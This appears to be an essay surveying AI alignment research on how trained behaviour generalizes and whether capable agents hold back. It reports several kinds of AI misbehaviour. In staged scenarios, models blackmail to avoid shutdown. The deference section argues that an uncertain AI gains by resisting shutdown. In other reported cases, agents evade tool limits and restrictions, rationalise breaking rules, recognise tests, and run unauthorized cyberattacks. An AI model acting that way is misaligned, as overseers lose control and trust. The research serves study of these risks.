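Hidden behaviour of this kind is hard to find by ordinary testing. If the cue appears in one prompt out of 1,000 and the model misbehaves on 22% of prompts with the cue, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about an 80% chance of finding no misbehaviour. A million prompts from users would produce about 220 bad answers. This supports premise 2, which requires only that large errors exist in some atypical states, but not premise 3, because these experiments don't show a model seeking out the cue.

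### Good conduct that spreads

Good behaviour can also carry over to unfamiliar situations. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

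| Further training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations are very unlike the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks, while in the scenarios the model itself has to act. Training on the advice also improved behaviour on a broader automated assessment more than training on the scenarios did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did in situations very different from the test.

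The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants the model to have. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

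Anthropic was testing its own methods on its own models, so results from other groups are valuable. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of the small model Mistral-7B that had no safety training. They gave it 500 examples of helpfulness and 500 examples of good answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts. Its answers about other kinds of harm also improved, including kinds they had filtered out of the data.

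The good answers followed one of four moral outlooks, and the model learned that outlook too. A model trained on narrow consequentialist examples, for instance, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about absolute duties. But the outlook that gave the best results on familiar kinds of harm didn't always generalize best to new ones.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described to four models a cautious character that would turn down risky bets over resources. Although these models had never seen the test's format, they did about as well as models trained directly on it, and in two of the four the character carried over to unfamiliar cases better than direct training did. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been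 given different descriptions of their intended character.

### When reward opposes character

Character training works less well when later training rewards the opposite behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming a test. They then rewarded the model for breaking one of these rules. In one experiment, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

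Without character training, the model's rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Character training limited the rate to 60% at step 60, but made little difference by step 120. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts held the rate to 65%. Character training also did not stop the model from learning to cheat on coding tasks, though the model still cheated less on short written tasks unlike those in training.

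The constitution still influenced the character-trained models' reasoning, though it no longer determined their behaviour. Before giving a harmful answer, these models argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The other model did this for only 34% of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary puzzle. The character-trained models' reasoning fits Turner's account of reward, since their rewarded answers followed thoughts about how to get round a rule.

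### Two copies in conversation

In all these experiments, people chose the unfamiliar situation, but models can also get into one without being led there. The Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, published at its release, describes 200 conversations in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other for thirty turns without a task. The copies almost always began to discuss consciousness. They often went on to express gratitude and explore spiritual themes, and finished with strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic had neither trained for this nor expected it. In tests where the model had a specific task, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within fifty turns.

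Feedback is a likely cause, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one. If every turn made the conversation 10% more spiritual, it would be about 17 times as spiritual after thirty turns. A tendency too weak to notice in a single reply could therefore dominate a long conversation.

These conversations are atypical in that few training examples can have resembled them. But the argument applies only to states that an agent brings about because they score well, whereas the copies drifted into bliss, with no sign of comparing options or aiming for it.

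Still, this weakens the hope that an agent will stay in familiar situations as long as it searches little, because the copies drifted into unfamiliar ones without any search. The copies did no harm, but the runaway doses in the balancing tasks probably came from a similar drift.

### Recognizable characters, unpredictable cues

The *content* of the misbehaviour mostly fits the first reading. A model that learned bad car advice began to act like a familiar sort of villain, and one that learned old bird names began to act like someone from the Victorian era. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more in a staged scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They think the model was falling back on what it had learned about AI from science fiction.

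Carlsmith similarly observes that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so to be helpful, to finish a task, or while playing a recognizable character, though he allows that some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, but he says this could change fast. He also finds some published samples of models' reasoning creepy and alien. Researchers who look inside networks may notice only the features they can name.

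The conditions under which misbehaviour appears fit the second reading better. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters can lead a model to start impersonating Hitler, and no person would respond that way. Dubiński and colleagues also found individual questions on which a model misbehaved less when its training data included more insecure code. Even the recognizable results surprised people. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in a description like "writes insecure code" suggests that a model will become generally evil.

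People may get better at predicting such results by measurement than by intuition. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's internal activity *before* the narrow training how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that the spread of a behaviour depends on how the character evoked by the training context relates to the model's default character. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a model showed a trained character inside and outside the subject of its training. Across five models and many ways of training, the two rates roughly followed one line:

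Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(rate inside),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve. With the invented values *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, a character that appears 50% of the time inside the subject appears 16% of the time outside it, and one that appears 90% of the time inside appears 61% of the time outside. The accuracy of the real predictions varied with the model and the subject.

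If models work with whole characters, their errors will tend to cluster. Imagine two models that each face 100 new situations and fail in one of them on average. The first fails independently with 1% probability in each situation, so its chance of failing more than five times is about 0.05%. The second has a 1% chance of adopting the wrong character, in which case it fails all 100 times. For premise 2, the second model is much more worrying, even though its failures would be easier to understand. The same mechanism helps developers when the model adopts the right character, which may be why a little good advice had such a large effect.

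### Good cases, bad cases and recognized tests

Carlsmith complains that pessimists use evidence one-sidedly. For example, he says, they count Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in 2023, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't count the absence of more such incidents as a sign that it is easy. He would not object if they said that they learn nothing from either and use the bad cases only as illustrations.

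The experiments on good conduct support him, because they show behaviour improving in situations unlike the training. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model always behaves well, while a bad one behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. The model then behaves well in ten tests in a row. If a bad model never recognizes tests, the probability that this model is bad falls from 50% to about 0.1%. If a bad model recognizes 95% of tests, the probability falls only to 44%.

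Models do recognize many tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. Recognizing tests therefore made this model's results look somewhat better than they should, but it didn't account for most of the good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

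Bad behaviour in a test can also be less informative when the model recognizes that the scenario is fictional. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. A model that plays the villain because it thinks the situation is fictional might not blackmail a real engineer, though it might also mistake a real situation for fiction.

Anthropic's assessments of its recent models are fairly favourable. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better aligned than other developers' models. But Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to serve a user's goal, and its internal activity suggested that it was aware of the transgression. In the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude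 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Failing to refuse people with bad aims is different from having bad aims.

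Wider searches continue to find problems. After its progress on the blackmail scenarios, Anthropic described simulated jobs in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Studying behaviour outside tests partly avoids the problem that models may recognise when they are being tested. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) covers some of this behaviour. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web-fetching tool.

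Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. All four can easily be read as the behaviour of someone too eager to finish a job. The last two are also small examples of the nearest unblocked neighbour, since the model took the closest route around a barrier.

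## The view that a capable agent would know its goal is uncertain and hold back

Premise 4 is that nothing in the agent steers it away from states where its approximate goal is badly wrong. The third reply is that a capable agent would avoid those states because it would know that it can be mistaken about what is worth doing. In Alex Turner's version, the agent must care about something and be able to think about its own thinking. In a Bayesian version, it must treat its goal as an estimate of what people want and track how reliable that estimate is.

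### Choosing how to search

In Turner's example, an agent wants diamonds and can predict the results of its own thought processes. It could look for ideas by simulating hostile superintelligences, but it predicts that they would trick it into a plan that produces few diamonds while seeming to produce many. It works on better ways of making diamonds instead. The agent needs no separate rule about caution, because fooling itself would leave it with fewer diamonds.

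Turner gives the human parallel of a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive. If he knows this about himself and doesn't want to behave that way, he will stay away from the house.

One of Turner's readers pointed out that an argmax agent considers the consequences of carrying out a given plan, but not of using a given *method* to choose plans. An agent that also considered the consequences of its method would foresee the optimizer's curse and choose a different one.

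In the example of the million plans, a very small suspicion is enough to make the agent careful. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the ten bad plans existing. If it searches every plan, its expected value is about 10 − 110*p*. If it keeps the best of 100 random draws, its expected value is about 9.9 − 0.1*p*. The smaller search is better whenever *p* is above about 0.09%.

On a harder task, the agent needs to be much more suspicious to hold back. Suppose one ordinary plan is worth 10 and all the others are worth 0. A hundred draws will almost certainly miss the good plan, so the full search looks better unless *p* is above about 9%, which is about a hundred times the previous threshold.

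Turner admits that he can't yet write a satisfying program for an agent that plans this way. But he says that effective reflective agents do exist, and that people often avoid ways of thinking they expect to mislead them.

### Discounting high scores

Roger Dearnaley reaches a similar conclusion in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* by considering what scientific work requires. A *value learner* is a system that tries to find out what people prefer while acting on its best current understanding. To do research, it has to compare rival hypotheses, notice when it is using a theory outside the conditions where the theory works, and correct for the optimizer's curse. Dearnaley argues that it would apply the same skills to its theory of human preferences. A system without these skills couldn't do reliable science, and he doubts it could threaten humanity.

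The simplest correction is to *shrink* each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. Someone choosing a restaurant does this when they give less weight to a perfect rating from two diners than to one from eight hundred. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the value of a plan with score *s* is then

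μ + (*s* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Let μ be 5 and τ be 3. If σ is 0.5 for familiar plans, a score of 10 becomes an estimate of 9.9. If the agent believes σ is 30 for unfamiliar plans, a score of 50 becomes only 5.4, so it chooses a familiar plan even after searching all million plans. But if it believes σ is 3, the score of 50 becomes 27.5 and it chooses a bad plan. The correction works here only if the agent thinks its errors about unfamiliar plans are typically about 9 points or more.

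Even the larger discount only makes a bad plan look average, so the agent would still choose it if all the ordinary plans were worth less than 5.4. Dearnaley therefore wants the agent to expect unfamiliar plans to be worse than average. People have arranged a city to suit themselves, so most random changes would damage it. An agent acting on a mistaken theory should expect its actions to push the world towards something like a wasteland. In the formula, this means a much lower μ for unfamiliar plans. With μ at −50 and σ at 30, a score of 50 becomes −49.

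He makes an exception for places that are already worse than a wasteland. Throwing grenades at random into a minefield might improve it for someone who has to walk across.

Dearnaley doesn't know how to build such a system from a neural network alone. His argument also covers only value learners, and he expects disaster from an AI with a fixed, hand-written goal. Even for value learners, skill at science may not be enough. Failed experiments reveal errors in a chemist's theory, and customer surveys could reveal errors in a theory of human preferences. But surveys would miss errors that the customers share, as when warehouse staff see a fake recording and approve of it.

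### The robot and the lava

An agent also needs a way to work out which parts of its goal to doubt. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent consider the situations its designer had in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. If the robot later encounters lava on the shortest route and takes the reward function literally, it goes straight through.

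The alternative robot treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. People interpret one another similarly. When someone says some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that not all are.

Let *w* be a list of points for each kind of terrain, and let *w̃* be the list that Alice wrote. The probability that *w* is what she really wants is

P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*c* *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*).

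P(*w*) is the robot's belief before it sees Alice's list. φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain the robot meets when it follows her list in the training environment. *c* is how good a designer the robot assumes she is, and Z(*w*) adjusts for how well the other lists she could have written would have done.

The training environment has no lava, so changing the points for lava changes neither exp(*c* *w*·φ̃) nor Z(*w*). Alice's list therefore leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

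Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1 point. The short route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and the long route crosses ten squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −20, 0 or 20 points.

| Points for a square of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −44 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 20 | 36 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −44 | −10 |

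A robot that maximizes the average still walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over many possible goals is equivalent to having one goal, the average of them all. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't make the robot careful. They have it choose the route whose worst plausible value is highest:

route = argmaxᵣ min_w *w*·φ(*r*),

where φ(*r*) records the terrain on route *r*. This robot takes the long way round.

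Averaging can also make the robot cautious if it expects unfamiliar things to be bad, as Dearnaley recommends. If it gave −20 a probability of 50% and the other two values 25% each, the short route would average −14, and the robot would take the long route.

The worst-case rule also helps with one kind of reward hacking. Suppose the robot has two sensors that always agree in training. After training, it encounters lava, which looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot can't tell which sensor Alice meant it to trust, so it heads for a target that both recognize.

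In simulations, a robot that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than one that followed the reward literally. It could do this without a lava detector, using 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The inverse reward design robot had a harder inference to make from the classifier's labels, because it had to find a reward that fitted the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward.

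### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent could apply the same worst-case reasoning to its whole understanding of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal agent that considers many theories about how the world works and what reward each action will bring. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. It then follows the policy

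π = argmax_π min_ν V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the long-term reward that theory ν predicts for policy π, and ν ranges over the theories it kept.

The agent can also ask a mentor, such as a human expert, to choose its next action. At each step, it picks a theory of the world and a theory of the mentor at random, in proportion to the probability it assigns each, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks for help if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

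The agent will probably not cause an unprecedented event, such as burning down the warehouse, if β is high enough. One of its theories agrees with the truth about everything so far, but predicts that the reward will be zero forever after a fire. Until there is a fire, no observation can distinguish this theory from the truth. If the agent keeps this theory, any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or ask the mentor. Its designers don't have to define a fire or even think of one.

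Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent causing such an event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the probability the agent originally gave to the theory about zero reward. If *w* is one in 1,000, a β of 99% guarantees nothing, because the bound is above 1. A β of 99.999% limits the risk to 1%. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the mentor chooses.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The agent may even do better than the mentor. For example, suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

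Cohen and Hutter apply the idea to tampering in an informal discussion. An agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on a number that someone types at a keyboard or on how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both theories seriously values the seizure no more highly than it would if the second theory were true, and the operators would presumably be unhappy. They warn that this reassuring argument needs more rigour than the worrying one it answers.

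Nobody could run this idealized agent in a complex world, because the calculations are intractable. The proofs also assume that one of the agent's theories is true.

### When the warning fails

An agent's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong. If that estimate leads the agent to rule out only nine of ten bad plans, a full search can still choose the tenth, just as it could if the agent's motive ruled out only nine.

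Extra warnings help if they fail independently. If two warnings each miss 10% of bad plans, the chance that at least one of ten bad plans gets past both is about 10%. With three such warnings, the chance is about 1%. But if all three depend on the same camera feeds, a fake recording may defeat them all.

Turner would answer that an agent that wants diamonds isn't looking for plans its warnings miss, so it would find the one bad plan without a warning only by accident. This is a good answer if the agent's habits lead it to consider mostly ordinary plans. It is weaker on a hard task, where the agent may try plan after plan until one triggers no warning. That plan may be the bad one its warnings miss, even though the agent never intended to exploit the gap.

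Cohen and Hutter's agent treats anything unprecedented as a possible disaster, so it doesn't need a separate warning for each danger. It also has to avoid many things that would have been harmless.

### Whose mistake counts

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objects that Turner's agent uses its own goal, not its designers' goal, to judge whether it is fooling itself. If its concept of diamonds includes clear quartz, it can check carefully that it isn't deceiving itself and still make huge amounts of quartz.

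Reflection can therefore protect a good goal from accidents, but it may protect a bad goal just as well. Someone who never tries cigarettes for fear of addiction is protecting their present desires. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change its goal, including training meant to correct that goal.

The Bayesian version is stronger here, provided that the agent's goal is to give people what they want. Such an agent has a reason to show someone a piece of quartz before it makes a mountain. But developers still have to instil this goal and distinguish it from a desire for approval. An agent that only wants approval will also consult people, and may use what it learns to win approval for bad plans.

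### Fully updated deference

Even an agent that starts out consulting people may stop once it thinks it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents this as an obstacle to keeping an AI correctable by making it uncertain about its goal. *Deference* here includes letting people switch the AI off because they may know its proper goal better than it does.

In the example, an AI thinks three goals are equally likely to be right and believes people know which one is. It starts pursuing the first, then sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It infers that the first goal is wrong and that each of the others has a 50% chance of being right. The table gives invented values for three of its options, measured by whichever goal is right.

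| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining goals | 0.4 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 0.7 |
| Prevent the shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 0.9 |

Shutting down is better than the compromise, even if the AI thinks people are less capable than it is. But preventing the shutdown is better still. An AI that expects to learn the right goal later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

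An AI has less reason to resist shutdown if it might learn the wrong goal. If pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0, the AI should prefer to shut down unless it has more than a 78% chance of identifying the right one. It would also gain little by resisting if it could learn just as well by asking questions while people kept control of the off switch.

Developers might try to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it can never learn its proper goal. Arbital argues that this would be self-defeating. If people's behaviour gives no clue to the right goal, the AI has no reason to think they would pursue it better than it would. It will eventually maximize the average of the goals it can't rule out.

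The argument is part of a dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and researchers around Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Inverse Reward Design*. Supporters of the uncertainty approach can reply that an AI that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer. This reply is reasonable, but it means uncertainty protects people from a bad goal only if the AI's way of learning eventually leads it to a good one.

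An AI can become certain of something false. Suppose it considers only two theories of what people want, and both are wrong. The first gives each choice the AI observes a probability of 0.6, and the second gives each 0.5. If the AI starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, then after 100 choices it will consider the first about 83 million times as likely as the second. More evidence of the same kind would increase its confidence further.

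An AI may also be uncertain about the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

Dearnaley is more hopeful, and claims in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* that a value learner will converge on the right goal if it starts close enough to it. The argument about deference concerns an AI that starts too far away, so both claims could be true. Developers would need to know how close a real system has to start, and neither argument establishes that.

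Cohen and Hutter's agent also consults its mentor less and less, but the bound on unprecedented events covers its whole lifetime, so its safety doesn't depend on continuing to defer. To keep that protection, it must stay pessimistic about new things even after it stops asking for help.

### The cost of holding back

The robot that avoids lava would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen gold before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot ask its designer more questions. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Like a quantilizer, an agent that rejects everything new is of little use for tasks nobody has done before.

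A moderately pessimistic agent might still be very useful. Cohen and Hutter suspect that people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real, given what they have already seen. Such an agent could outperform people by using these patterns and ignoring doubtful ones.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in the warehouse, and the agent doesn't know whether there is a fire. It will lose between 0 and 100 points if it does nothing, and between 10 and 30 if it turns on the sprinklers. An agent that compares worst cases turns on the sprinklers. If its designers had assumed that doing nothing never loses points, it would do nothing even if the building were on fire.

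Inverse reward design involves a related choice, because the worst-case rule can give different answers depending on which outcome is assigned zero reward. *Inverse Reward Design* considers assigning zero to the robot's starting state, which tends to make the robot stay put when it is very unsure. In the lava simulations, the average terrain the robot met in training worked best as the baseline. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to make a policy risk-averse. The best baseline probably depends on the situation, so designers can't rely on one definition of holding back.

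Caution also takes time. Dearnaley thinks that once AI can do research, progress may depend more on surveying people about what they want from inventions than on inventing things. Developers in a race would then be tempted to make their systems less careful.

### Asking permission and going ahead

Some current models do notice doubtful cases. One agent in the Hugging Face incident asked the others for permission to email a researcher and accepted their refusal. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since observed a model that often asked for permission and then attacked anyway.

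Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation with the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In some runs, the model attacked software outside the scope of its task and used fake identities to deceive the developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how the model compared with two earlier ones. A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on.

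| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack | Asked for permission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |

When Astra asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its operators would approve, a reply that it would get whatever they thought leaves that chance at 30%. An agent that asked because it cared about the answer should then have stopped or asked again.

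Because the reply arguably left the decision to the model, AISI also tried clearer instructions that limited the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model summarized earlier failed attempts and then proposed an unauthorized attack. It sometimes justified its actions by claiming the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it. The models that Khursheed and colleagues rewarded for breaking a rule also argued that their rules didn't apply.

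The newest of the three models attacked most often, which counts against a simple form of the third reply, that greater ability brings greater caution. But Dearnaley's argument concerns value learners, and nothing suggests that OpenAI built Astra as one. The figures also depend on skill as well as willingness, because a weaker model may have tried to attack and failed. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. AISI still thinks the model could attempt such attacks outside one.

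Later in September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. Refusing a dangerous request from a user is a different skill from recognizing, during a permitted task, that the next step needs someone's approval.
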